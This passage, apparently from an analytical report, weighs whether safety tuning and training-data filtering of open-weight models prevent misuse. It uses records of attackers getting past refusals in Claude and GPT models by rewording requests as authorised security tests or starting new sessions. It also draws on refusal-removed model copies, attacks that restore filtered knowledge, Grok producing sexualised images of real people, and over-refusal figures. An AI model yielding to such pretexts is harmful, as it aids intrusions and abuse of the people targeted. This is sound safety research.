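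Friction should also work better if more developers apply it. This is a reasonable argument for common standards, but the benefit depends on nearly every developer adopting them, as the earlier example of three developers with equivalent models showed. When simple bypasses work most of the time on a leading open model such as GLM-5.3, stricter tuning of a weaker model will have little effect on attackers who want GLM-5.3's abilities.

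The argument that refusals don't stop attackers often begins with skilled ones, but an incident that Uren recounts suggests that attackers may not even need skill. A young man in Addis Ababa used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models with stronger safeguards than most open ones, to break into at least 14 companies. He gave vague instructions, left his CV on the machine he was attacking from, and told the models that the companies had authorised the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he toned down the wording and carried on.

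That is strong evidence that d can be close to zero for hacking, where a criminal's request looks just like a security tester's, but weaker evidence about requests with few innocent explanations. The Tech Against Terrorism tests covered 27 models and allowed only one attempt at each prompt. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those about operational security and planning. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers changed the stated reason from causing harm to doing research. So refusals do turn some people away, but how many depends heavily on the subject and on whether people think to lie about their purpose.

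Critics also say that what it takes to get round refusal training matters little, because people can easily find copies online with the refusals already removed. Two such copies complied with 89% and 100% of the requests in the same tests, so anyone who obtains one faces few further obstacles. But people won't necessarily look for a copy just because one is available, and none can be available on the day a model comes out. The objection is strongest some weeks after release, for people who already know that such copies exist.

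Refusals also burden people with good reasons to ask, such as security staff, who are among the most likely to ask questions that sound like attacks. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model purely on hostile prompts cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 11.5% to 2–3%. But it also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests worded like attacks from 20–22% to 74–84%. A 3-billion-parameter model refused 90% or more of these requests.

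Defenders could remove the refusals too. If that costs a criminal $60, it costs a hospital's security team about the same. But the hospital may have rules against running software from an anonymous source, which wouldn't stop a criminal. Cheap removal therefore doesn't eliminate the burden on defenders, and may leave them with a worse tool than criminals have. Better-targeted training is more promising, because the damage in that study came from the choice of training data, not from refusal training itself.

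False assurance seems to me the hardest worry to dismiss, because it comes from the developers' own testing. A developer that tests only the official version of an open model does not learn how the modified versions people will be running a month later behave. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release against deliberate retraining for harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that open releases need a different margin of safety, because developers lose most later controls once the weights are released. These are reasons not to count refusals when deciding whether a model is safe to release, though they are not reasons to leave refusals out.

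### Safeguards meant to survive modification

If refusals are this easy to remove, a developer could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the full collection and the others after removing documents related to dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A less strict version used a second program to restore some harmless documents to the final stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

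The researchers measured the result with questions on harmless biology as a proxy for dangerous biology. They found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard four-choice test, so they removed questions that other models could guess and added a format that doesn't show the choices side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

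The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. This took 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two H200 chips. The models still showed substantial resistance, which lasted more than ten times as long as that of models with the best earlier defences. Further training on unrelated text soon undid those earlier defences, but it did not give the filtered models dangerous knowledge.

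At an assumed $3 an hour for each chip, the computing for the attack would cost about $100. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text may be the main obstacle, since the harmless stand-in dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. If they are right, C would rise from an amount a hobbyist can afford to one that few people would spend on something they then give away. But one person could still pay it for everyone, and nobody yet knows how much text an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

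A simpler way round filtering is to put the missing information in the prompt. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding a defence that disrupts how a model processes such text blocked this, until further training removed that defence. No combination of defences withstood both attacks together. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage can read it without a model. That is a fair point about a single fact, but it applies less to a novice who needs help choosing between papers and understanding them. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model with knowledge of a field would also search it better, as human experts do, but they knew of no direct test on large models.

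It is also unclear how far the result extends. The models were small and had not been trained to follow instructions, and Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective when OpenAI tried a version of it on gpt-oss. Removing toxic text doesn't reliably stop a model being toxic, probably because writing insults takes no specialist knowledge, and the same is presumably true of scam messages. In cybersecurity, attackers need largely the same knowledge as programmers, so a developer might not be able to filter it out without making the model worse at programming.

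Defences added after the main training have done worse. Hossain and colleagues tested five published models with such defences, then applied seven defences themselves to three other models. The most successful published defence, TAR, lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. With careful tuning, another defence, Booster, cut one model's harmfulness score after a weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength attack, every version tuned this way still scored 0.82 or higher.

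Such failures are common when outsiders test these defences. Casper and colleagues observe that inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while independent testers find that the best last only several hundred steps. Filtering has a better record but has not yet had the same scrutiny, because O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models and Hossain and colleagues did not examine filtering.

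### When an unfiltered substitute exists

Even a perfect filter affects only one model and the models derived from it. Suppose 100 people always use the best tool available, and each has a 10% chance of causing an incident with a new unfiltered model.

| What the developer releases | Best tool available to attackers | Chance of success | Incidents | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, unfiltered model | The new model | 10% | 10 | – |
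| Model with refusals only | An equally good refusal-removed copy | 10% | 10 | 0 |
| Filtered model | An older unfiltered model | 4% | 4 | 6 |
| Filtered model | The new model, supplied with the right papers | 8% | 8 | 2 |
| Filtered model | A rival's equally good unfiltered model | 10% | 10 | 0 |

Refusals fail in the second row because the best substitute is a copy of the new model with the refusals removed. Filtering helps in the third row because every copy lacks the knowledge, which leaves attackers with an older and weaker model. Filtering also affects people who would have kept using the tuned model and got past its refusals by rewording their requests.

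In the last row, filtering does no better than refusals. The rival's model might come out the following month, or thousands of people might already have downloaded it. Filtering is therefore most valuable in a model that would otherwise be the first to give novices serious help with something like a biological weapon, and it keeps that value only until someone releases an unfiltered model that can give the same help. Making the filtered model harder to modify wouldn't delay that release.

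## What records of real misuse show about attackers' choice of model

Model copies with refusals removed undermine safety tuning only if attackers use them. Evidence of what attackers use comes from model-sharing sites, criminals' chats and files, and developers who catch people misusing closed models. All of it is relevant to the leaving share, d, and the switching share, s, but only a few records show what someone did right after a refusal.

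### The supply of refusal-removed copies

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the security firm 10a Labs (2026), gives the most detailed count of uncensored models. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest a model is uncensored, some in Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed everything published by 15 prolific makers of such models. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and rejected about 30% as false matches. Among models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, the researchers found 3,471 originals, whose makers had removed the refusals themselves, and 8,164 compressed copies, mostly made by other people so that the models would run on ordinary computers.

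These totals count pages on the site, so the same model can appear more than once. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, and the search did not cover other sites or private collections.

At least 1,055 people or groups had made originals, and 61% of them had published only one. Compression is far more concentrated, with three accounts producing 52% of the compressed copies. One of those accounts, which had published 936 compressed copies, is no longer on Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says that copies of that account's models still circulate. Even so, acting against the few big redistributors would reduce availability more than acting against the thousand or so makers.

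The supply also grew faster after an automated removal tool appeared in late 2025. Makers had been publishing about 89 originals a month, and they published about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

### Ease of use matters more than the number of copies

10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub for applications that use or recommend these models and found 1,643. About 37% are general chatbots, 16% are cybersecurity tools and 16% process documents. The researchers classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on the model not refusing. They called the rest ambiguous, since the same chatbot could help a novelist or a scammer.

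New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up several months before the removal tool came out, which suggests that the number of available models did not drive it. At that time, Ollama, a program that downloads a model and runs it on the user's own computer with a single command, was maturing. Of the applications, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions, and 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face.

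The timing is only weak evidence, because models improved during 2025 and AI coding tools made every kind of application quicker to write. The concentration on a few models is better evidence. 30% of the applications use the Dolphin family of models, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to its place in Ollama's catalogue. Such a large share for one family would be odd if all 3,471 originals were equally good substitutes, so people seem to take whatever works straight away.

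Models that work straight away may be old and weak. One GitHub user's hacking assistant and malware generator both run on a Dolphin version of Mixtral 8x7B, which dates from 2023. People who remove refusals from models also favour small ones, and 41% of all the entries have 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copy of the newest model with its refusals removed is a perfect substitute (e = 1) but needs a rented server, while a small older model has an e of 0.3 and runs on a laptop. If 90% of the people who switch choose the small model, the average e for everyone who switches is 0.37. Tuning would then prevent 63% of the harm from these people, assuming those who choose the better copy are no more dangerous than the rest. An estimate based only on the best available copy would be 0%. People who choose that copy are probably more dangerous, so the true figure would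 be lower than 63%.

Strong substitutes are also becoming easier to use. According to 10a Labs, one company sells access to a model with its refusals removed for $0.20 per million input tokens. *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, October 2026) links to two more services that run such models for customers. Some of this hosting is now an ordinary business with a website, though Saxe had expected a black market.

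### Criminal services and forums

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), an academic study of the same supply, counted many more models. It traced how 17,104 models on Hugging Face derive from one another and identified 11,598 as "uncensored". The total is larger partly because three-quarters of these are compressed copies, and partly because it includes models that never had safeguards, such as base models. The most downloaded is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose base model with about 20 million downloads, few of which can have been related to crime.

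The researchers also looked for services built on these models. Among 853 web applications that advertised uncensored AI, they identified the underlying models of 65 and confirmed that 52 used an open model without safeguards. Most of the 52 offered sexual role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

About 71% of the 52 also offered a closed model or one with safeguards. The operator of one erotic role-play site ran two open models with their refusals removed, under its own names, and gave customers on more expensive plans access to stronger models, including GPT-4o. Some customers of an uncensored service evidently value ability enough to pay more for a model that sometimes refuses.

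Lin and colleagues classed 6% of the GitHub applications they reviewed as malicious, far below the 25% that 10a Labs reported later. Two reviewers checked 229 applications by hand and found that most were for harmless local use. Only 14 were designed for malicious services, all of them sexual role-play or storytelling. The two teams used different searches and definitions, so the higher figure does not show that misuse grew.

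Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums, and only 32 concerned uncensored models. Twenty of those promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to set up a free alternative to the chatbots that criminals sell one another. One of those chatbots, WormGPT, supposedly ran on GPT-J-6B, an early base model, so at least one seller thought a base model was a good enough substitute. The small number of listings could mean that demand was low or that people were discussing uncensored models in private channels.

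*Malla*, a 2024 study summarised by Lin and colleagues, examined 212 malicious AI services and identified eight models behind them. Some services were already using open models without safeguards, while others jailbroke models that had them.

More recent forum discussion suggests that some criminals don't need a modified copy. Soon after Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, users of Russian-language forums remarked that the official version was easy to talk out of its refusals, often with a very simple cover story, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. An analyst at the security firm Halcyon told Axios that attackers could now use GLM-5.2 instead of the malicious chatbots, jailbreaks and stolen account keys they had been buying from other criminals. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, the consultant who described the forum posts, added that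 much of the AI-written attack code found in real use was poor because attackers' skill had not caught up with their ambitions.

### Criminals who kept using closed models

Several well-documented attackers kept using closed models even though anyone can download a model that never refuses. The young man in Addis Ababa, described in the previous section, toned down his wording whenever a closed model refused. Anthropic's November 2025 report on an espionage campaign describes a similar approach by a group that the company believed was working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, after telling the model that it worked for a legitimate security firm.

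CyberXero, a criminal who breaks into computer systems and makes money from the access, was still using Claude Code in 2026, according to *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (The Hacker News, 2026). The security firm SOCRadar found the attacker's working files on a server left open to the internet. The files showed Claude Code directing 51 specialised agents. In one automated run, the attacker scanned 4,708 targets and got into the control panels of 429 websites. When Claude refused, CyberXero started a new session or described the work as an authorised test of the attacker's own systems. SOCRadar traces the activity back to at least July 2026, when GLM-5.2 was already free to download.

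SOCRadar found a second set of files, belonging to associates of two ransomware gangs, INC and The Gentlemen, which steal or lock up data and demand payment. AI models carried out the intrusions while a person approved each step. The logs contain 8,257 messages from 133 sessions. According to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026), the operator reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many developers and lets users switch between them with almost no effort. Yet when a model refused, the operator rewrote the request as an authorised security exercise instead of switching to another model.

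These are some of the few records of what attackers did immediately after a refusal, and they suggest that d is close to zero for skilled hackers. They don't establish what d would be for an open-weight model, although the operator may already have been using one, since OpenRouter carries them too. A closed developer can ban accounts, which should push more attackers to leave. But the best closed models have been better at long attacks, which gives attackers a reason to put up with refusals. Attackers wouldn't have that reason to stay with an open model that had several equally good rivals.

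Attackers who use closed models also don't have to set up and check a copy. Like the Addis Ababa case, these cases involve hacking, so they provide little evidence about what someone seeking instructions for a weapon would do.

### One ransomware gang, several models

The best evidence of how criminals choose between models comes from a partial leak of the internal chats of a gang called the Gentlemen. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke the Gentlemen* describes chats in which the gang's operators discuss tools, victims and payouts with the affiliates who carry out attacks for a share of the proceeds.

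The members chose models by task. The threat-intelligence firm KELA found them discussing Chinese or uncensored models, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, for coding and technical work. One member had built a control panel with AI in three days but stressed that people still had to understand and correct the output. According to a timeline from Ransom-ISAC, a group that shares information about ransomware, members shared AI models in February 2026, and in April they shared an uncensored version of Qwen and rented a graphics processor for data analysis.

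According to a summary of Gambit Security's research by the technology vendor Falcon Internet, one of the gang's affiliates broke into at least eight organisations around the same time with the help of Claude Sonnet 4.6, feeding it error messages and firewall responses as the attack went on. Gambit's researchers note that older versions of a model may accept tasks that newer ones decline. If so, an attacker can get round a closed developer's stricter training by using an older version while the developer still offers it.

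Within about a year, the gang and its associates used Claude, models on OpenRouter, and open models with refusals removed. Recording them as having switched or not switched would be misleading. An affiliate might use a closed model for an intrusion and an open one for another task, so d and s are better estimated per task than per person.

Attackers may also choose open models for privacy rather than to avoid refusals. A gang going through stolen files may want a model on a rented machine so that no AI company can see what it is doing. The chats as described don't include the reason. Anyone who prefers an open model for privacy would use it even if closed models never refused, so that choice provides no evidence about s.

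In another case, Google reported in November 2025 that a Russian state-backed group had used malware in Ukraine that generated its commands by querying a hosted copy of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The malware requested ordinary commands for copying files and collecting system details, which few models would refuse to provide. The case shows that real attackers use open-weight models, but not that they chose them to avoid refusals.

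### The months after GLM-5.3

If refusals and restricted access had been preventing many attacks, the release of a strong open model that rarely refuses should have led to a rise in attacks. GLM-5.3 was a rough test of this. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu announced the model on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. The finished model was still easy to misuse and was nearly as good as Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits.

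By early October, few if any serious attacks had been publicly attributed to it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April (quoted in his *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). He argued that security incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. He thought people alarmed about open models had made a testable prediction that was on course to fail.

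A rush of disclosures of critical software flaws then followed, which people online called "Black October". The flaws included PHP2Shell, a pair that affected the many websites running on the programming language PHP. Reports of break-ins also increased.

On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by the earlier piece but was nervous about it. He thought "fine" suited readers who already expected a difficult period but understated the disruption for everyone else. He also gave more credit to the AI safety researchers who had calmly predicted a new period of instability. But he still thought the strongest warnings had been exaggerated, including the podcast host Rob Wiblin's statement in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

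Lambert also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. He cited an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, described by Lee (2026) in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. In it, GLM-5.3 created working exploits from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 per exploit. A criminal would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

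Fasano and colleagues reached a different conclusion in late September, before the surge. They judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, though they acknowledged that defenders benefit too. Saxe had already made a similar case about GLM-5.2, warning that open models would let attackers look for unknown flaws "in the shadows". If he is right, we should expect few publicly attributed attacks, at least at first. But he thinks the debate has focused too much on keeping the best models from attackers.

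How much the quiet period shows depends on how often anyone would notice such an attack and trace it to a model. Suppose investigators make 30% of attacks public within about a month and can identify the model in a tenth of those. Each attack then has a 3% chance of being publicly linked to GLM-5.3. The chance of seeing no such link would be 54% if there had been 20 attacks, and about 0.2% if there had been 200. On these invented figures, the quiet month is good evidence against a large wave of attacks but almost no evidence against a few dozen. It fits Lambert's claim of no sudden jump, but it doesn't rule out the harm that worried Fasano and colleagues.

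### Why the timing cannot settle the cause

GLM-5.3 came out about two months before the surge, but so much else was changing that the timing is weak evidence that the model caused it. Most people who disclose flaws are defenders, and they were also using AI. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Researchers usually give a software maker weeks or months to fix a flaw before disclosing it publicly, so they may have found some of the flaws disclosed in October before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

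Other capable models, both open and closed, also appeared that summer and autumn. Disclosing a flaw also leads to attacks, because criminals try to use it before everyone has installed the fix. A rise in break-ins could therefore follow a rise in disclosures even if no attacker had used an open model.

It is also hard to identify the model used in an individual attack. The security team Unit 42 described a break-in at a European government agency in which the attackers reached password data within two hours. Their commands were formatted to make the output easy for an AI model to read. Unit 42 first blamed the PHP2Shell flaws but later withdrew that assessment because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in, as The Hacker News reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). If investigators can't be sure which flaw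 an attacker used, they will often struggle to say which model wrote the commands. The label "AI-assisted", which The Hacker News applied to an attack in *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), covers both open and closed models.

Better evidence would link particular attacks to a particular model, for instance through files on a seized computer. Researchers could also compare attacks before and after the release of weights for a model that was first launched as a hosted service. If attacks with traces of the model increase only after people can download it, the increase probably comes from local use. Moonshot AI, for example, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and promised the weights by 4 November. But two weeks is a short time in which to see a difference, and some attackers would need longer to set the model up.

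Even if GLM-5.3 were proven to have been used in some of the attacks, the number of those attacks would only be the most that stricter tuning could have directly prevented. For example, attackers might have used the model in 50 attacks. If stricter tuning had driven them away from it in 20 of those, but they had switched to an equally good copy in 10 of the 20, the tuning would have prevented 10 attacks.

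### Attackers who leave no record

Public records don't give a representative sample of attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic can study people who misuse their own models, but they usually can't track those who switch to other models. Developers receive no logs from models that run on an attacker's own computer. SOCRadar found both sets of files because the criminals had left their servers open, so its cases may over-represent careless people. The records also omit people who gave up after a model refused to help.

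These gaps can badly distort estimates of d and s. In the invented example below, a closed model has just refused 100 would-be attackers.

| What they do next | Number of people | Chance of becoming public | Public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the request and stay | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Switch to an open model on their own computer | 40 | 2.5% | 1 |
| Give up | 20 | 0% | 0 |

Of the 100 people, 60 left, so the true value of d, the share who leave, is 0.6. Of those 60, 40 switched, so the true value of s, the share of leavers who switch, is two-thirds. An analyst who had only the 11 public cases would see one person leave and that person switch, and would estimate d at 0.09 and s at 1. If substitutes are 80% as effective and the 100 people are equally dangerous, refusals prevent 28% of the harm, but the analyst would calculate about 2%.

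Missing cases tend to make refusals look less useful than they are, mainly because the records leave out people who gave up. The cases of criminals who reworded their requests are good evidence that determined hackers can carry on after a refusal, but they can't show how many less determined people stopped at the first one.

Download counts have the opposite problem, because they include many people who aren't attackers. Hobbyists, novelists, security staff and researchers all download models with refusals removed, and an automated system may download the same model thousands of times. The counts also don't show whether a refusal prompted a download.

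The leaked chats from The Gentlemen avoid one of these biases, because they record the gang's discussions of both open and closed models. They show that the gang regularly used open models, which closed-model developers' misuse reports would mostly miss. That is a reason to suspect that criminals use open models more than the published cases suggest. But the chats come from people who had already committed themselves to crime, and the value of refusals depends partly on their effect on people who never did.

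## Image generators as natural experiments in switching

Records of language-model misuse come mostly from people who were caught or left files exposed. Image generators provide broader evidence on switching, because safer and less safe versions have been available side by side since 2022 and hosting sites publish counts of what people make with each. Two episodes support different conclusions about switching. In one, users of an open-weight model stayed with an older checkpoint when the new one was worse at generating sexual content. In the other, a popular chatbot began producing sexualised pictures of real people on request, and people asked for huge numbers of them even though specialised tools already existed.

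### The filter in Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stable Diffusion is a family of open-weight models that turn a written description into a picture. The company Runway released version 1.5 in October 2022, with computing power from another company, Stability AI. Stability AI released version 2.0 a month later. According to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company had used an automatic filter to remove adult content from the training images.

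This was closer to the filtering of biology documents described earlier than to refusal training, since the model never learned to decline a request and was just bad at fulfilling it. The difference matters little for testing what people do next, because someone who wanted a sexual image couldn't easily get one from the new version but could still get one from the old.

Users objected at once. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) called the company's choices controversial within a week of the release. The Decoder quotes a moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a community for AI-made adult images, who complained that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing certain things. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, replied that people could train sexual content back into the model, and that no critic had given a good reason to release a model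 trained on both sexual content and pictures of children.

Some of the complaints were unrelated to sexual content. The filter had also removed many ordinary photographs of people, so version 2.0 was worse at drawing them. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) announced a version with a less aggressive filter, which still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes. Version 2 also had a new text encoder, the part of the model that interprets the user's description, and many prompts that had worked well with version 1 no longer did.

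### Which version people used

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) has the best figures on what users did. It searched Civitai, a large site for sharing image models and pictures, for three terms that indicate sexual content. The searches returned at least 179,345 results for version 1, 128 for the two releases of version 2 combined, and more than 300,000 for SDXL, which followed in July 2023. Stability AI appears to have stopped filtering out sexual content for SDXL, although its technical report doesn't cover this.

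Sexual use therefore fell when the filter was introduced and rose again when it was apparently removed. This is better evidence of the filter's effect than a single before-and-after comparison, but it doesn't isolate that effect because, as the paper acknowledges, the models' design and the community's preferences also changed. SDXL was a much larger model, and people had reasons to prefer it for every kind of picture.

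The behaviour of the official models doesn't explain the pattern either. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) tested three versions on the same 1,300 or so prompts, many of them chosen to provoke unsafe images, and scored the results with an automatic checker. The average unsafe score was 0.175 for version 1.5, 0.100 for version 2.1 and 0.065 for SDXL. SDXL was the safest of the three as released, yet it went on to have the most sexual content. People who want such content mostly use versions that somebody has trained further, so they care about how well a model responds to that training.

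Most of the people missing from version 2 were still using version 1, so a developer that looked only at its own release would have overestimated how much harm the filter prevented, since 128 results is over 99.9% fewer than 179,345. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filter drove away everyone who would have used version 2 for abusive images, that 95% of them used version 1.5 instead, and that version 1.5 worked 90% as well for that purpose. The filter would then have prevented 14.5% of the harm.

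Nobody has measured those inputs. The search results are counts of pictures and models, most of them probably legal adult content, and nobody tracked individual users from one version to another. Still, the switching share, s, was probably high, because both versions ran on the same kind of home computer and anyone who had installed version 1 could keep using it.

### What investigators of child abuse imagery found

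In June 2023, researchers at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, and the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that offenders were also using the older version, 1.5, to make child sexual abuse imagery. Six months later, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known abuse images in LAION-5B, the public collection of web images from which the developers had drawn the training data. The paper also described version 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery and attributed this to users' dissatisfaction with the later, more filtered versions.

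Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) reported that models based on version 1.5 were still the most popular means of making this material in the dark-web communities it studied, two years after a filtered alternative came out. Photorealistic AI-made images remained around 1% of the abuse files those communities shared, but the photorealistic share of AI-made images had risen from 66% to about 83%.

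Thorn doubts that training version 1.5 more carefully would have made much difference by itself, because hobbyists, not companies, had added the sexual content to the versions that offenders preferred. Version 2 gives some reason to question this, since hobbyists could have retrained it in the same way, as Mostaque had pointed out, and hardly any did. But they had no need to while version 1.5 was available, and nobody knows whether they would have done so if every version had been filtered.

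*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined fake nude images and videos of real people on the forum 4chan and found that all of the predominant models used to make them were open. One was Wan, a video model whose developers say they filtered inappropriate material out of its training data. People have since trained it to produce sexual content. When developers filter a model's training data, misusers may switch to an older model if it is good enough, and someone may undo the filtering if it isn't.

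### The withdrawal of version 1.5

In late August 2024, version 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face, its main host. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that its two authors had been asking the companies involved why they still offered the model. Hugging Face told them that it had not removed the model. Runway had removed it, and ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained.

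People had downloaded Stable Diffusion v1.5 from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in the month before its removal. Other sites kept their copies, along with hundreds of models derived from it, and users soon uploaded archive copies to Hugging Face, at least one of them identical to the original. Some months later, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) still found over 3 million monthly downloads of version 1.5 on Hugging Face.

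The two figures show that use of the model continued on a very large scale after the withdrawal. They don't show that the withdrawal halved its use, because they may cover different pages and automated systems account for an unknown part of both. No one has published a count of abuse imagery from before and after the removal, and offenders had almost two years to save the model before it was removed.

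Better models did draw people away from version 1.5. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 downloadable models on Civitai for generating pictures of particular real people, which had been downloaded close to 15 million times. Of about 2,000 such models they examined more closely on the two sites, 96% depicted women. New uploads jumped in August 2024, when another developer released Flux, a more capable open model. By December, 44% of the new Flux add-ons on Civitai were for imitating real people.

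*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) later surveyed eight sites for image models advertised for uses the sites restrict, mainly sexual content but also copyrighted characters. Where the underlying model was known, SDXL and its descendants accounted for about 64% and versions 1 and 2 together for 22%. An older checkpoint is therefore a strong substitute at first but a weaker one as newer models improve. If Stability AI had filtered SDXL as it filtered version 2, the filter might have prevented more harm, because version 1.5 would have been further behind.

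Removing files from one site has also had limited effect. Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, an archive site with no published content policy added a large batch of models from Civitai.

Wang and colleagues found that 997 models removed from Civitai were still publicly accessible on the archive. The archive copies other sites, so this shows that the files survived, not that their makers or users moved. The makers seem to have changed little, since they added 451 restricted models to Civitai in April and 446 in May.

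### Grok and the value of convenience

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to alter photographs of real people, typically to put a woman in a bikini or underwear. They could do this by replying to someone's photo, and Grok posted the result publicly.

The New York Times estimated that Grok posted about 4.4 million images in nine days, of which at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. It classified a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result. It didn't examine the prompts, so its figure includes pictures of invented people and of people who had consented. Its definition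 of "sexualised" also covered swimwear, which helps explain why its total is higher.

On 9 January 2026, X allowed only paying subscribers to generate images through Grok's public replies. Several days later, after regulators in various countries had intervened, X said it had blocked Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards could still generate some of these images.

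None of this required a new capability. In 2024, IEEE Spectrum had described dozens of "undressing" services that people could find through a web search and pay for by credit card. A surge of millions of images in days is hard to explain as mainly those services' customers switching to Grok, which suggests that the services had not already met the demand. Many of Grok's users had probably never looked for a specialised tool, and made the images because the option was in front of them.

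Besides its convenience, the feature had publicity and a public audience. Musk had drawn attention to it by posting a picture of himself in a bikini, and a fad followed. Public replies also let users humiliate a woman in front of her own followers, which is harder to do through a private website. The estimates can't separate these causes, and they don't show how many people used other tools beforehand.

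The two counts also don't track where people went afterwards, because both end in early January and cover only images posted on X. To measure displacement, researchers would need traffic or payment data from the undressing services before and after the restrictions, or a survey of people who had used Grok in this way.

Suppose refusals from the start would have turned away 80% of these users, and a tenth of those turned away would have switched to a specialised service that worked equally well. Refusals would then have prevented 72% of the harm. If the specialised service's images were twice as harmful because they were fully nude, the figure would be 64%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how refusals can prevent most of a harm even when users could find a perfect substitute with a web search.

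### Why the two cases differ

The cases are compatible because the users differed in how prepared they were to switch. People who ran Stable Diffusion had already installed the software, so using an older checkpoint required only one more file. Most Grok users had installed nothing and perhaps had no plan. The switching share was probably high among Stable Diffusion users and low among Grok users, so an average over both would not describe either group.

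For open-weight language models, this suggests that refusals prevent the most harm when people use the official version through an app or website that someone else runs, and less when people run models themselves. But this distinction is weakening. Wang and colleagues found that people could use 3,928 of the restricted image models through a single commercial service, without downloading them.

Neither case had a control group, Grok is a closed service, and harmful images differ from cyberattacks and weapons. Anyone can quickly judge whether an image is good enough and easily try again, and a single success can do damage. An old checkpoint therefore works better as a substitute in image generation than in a long intrusion, where GLM-5.2 fell far behind its successor. Because images are easy to make, many of the users are casual, and casual users are the easiest to deter. Someone building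 a weapon needs far more skill and patience, and is less likely to have started because of a feature on a social network.

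## Displacement studies from crime, suicide prevention and online markets

Neither image-generator episode had a control group, so they don't show how much of the harm moved elsewhere. Criminologists have worked on that problem for decades, and other researchers have studied it in suicide prevention and illegal online markets. Most of the blocked harm never came back in some cases, but it returned within weeks in others.

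### Measuring where crime goes

Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, describes a method that compares crime in three areas before and after a preventive measure. The treated area is where the police or others act. The buffer is where the crime would most plausibly go, often the surrounding streets. The control area resembles the treated one but is out of reach of the measure, so it shows what would probably have happened anyway. The weighted displacement quotient combines the counts:

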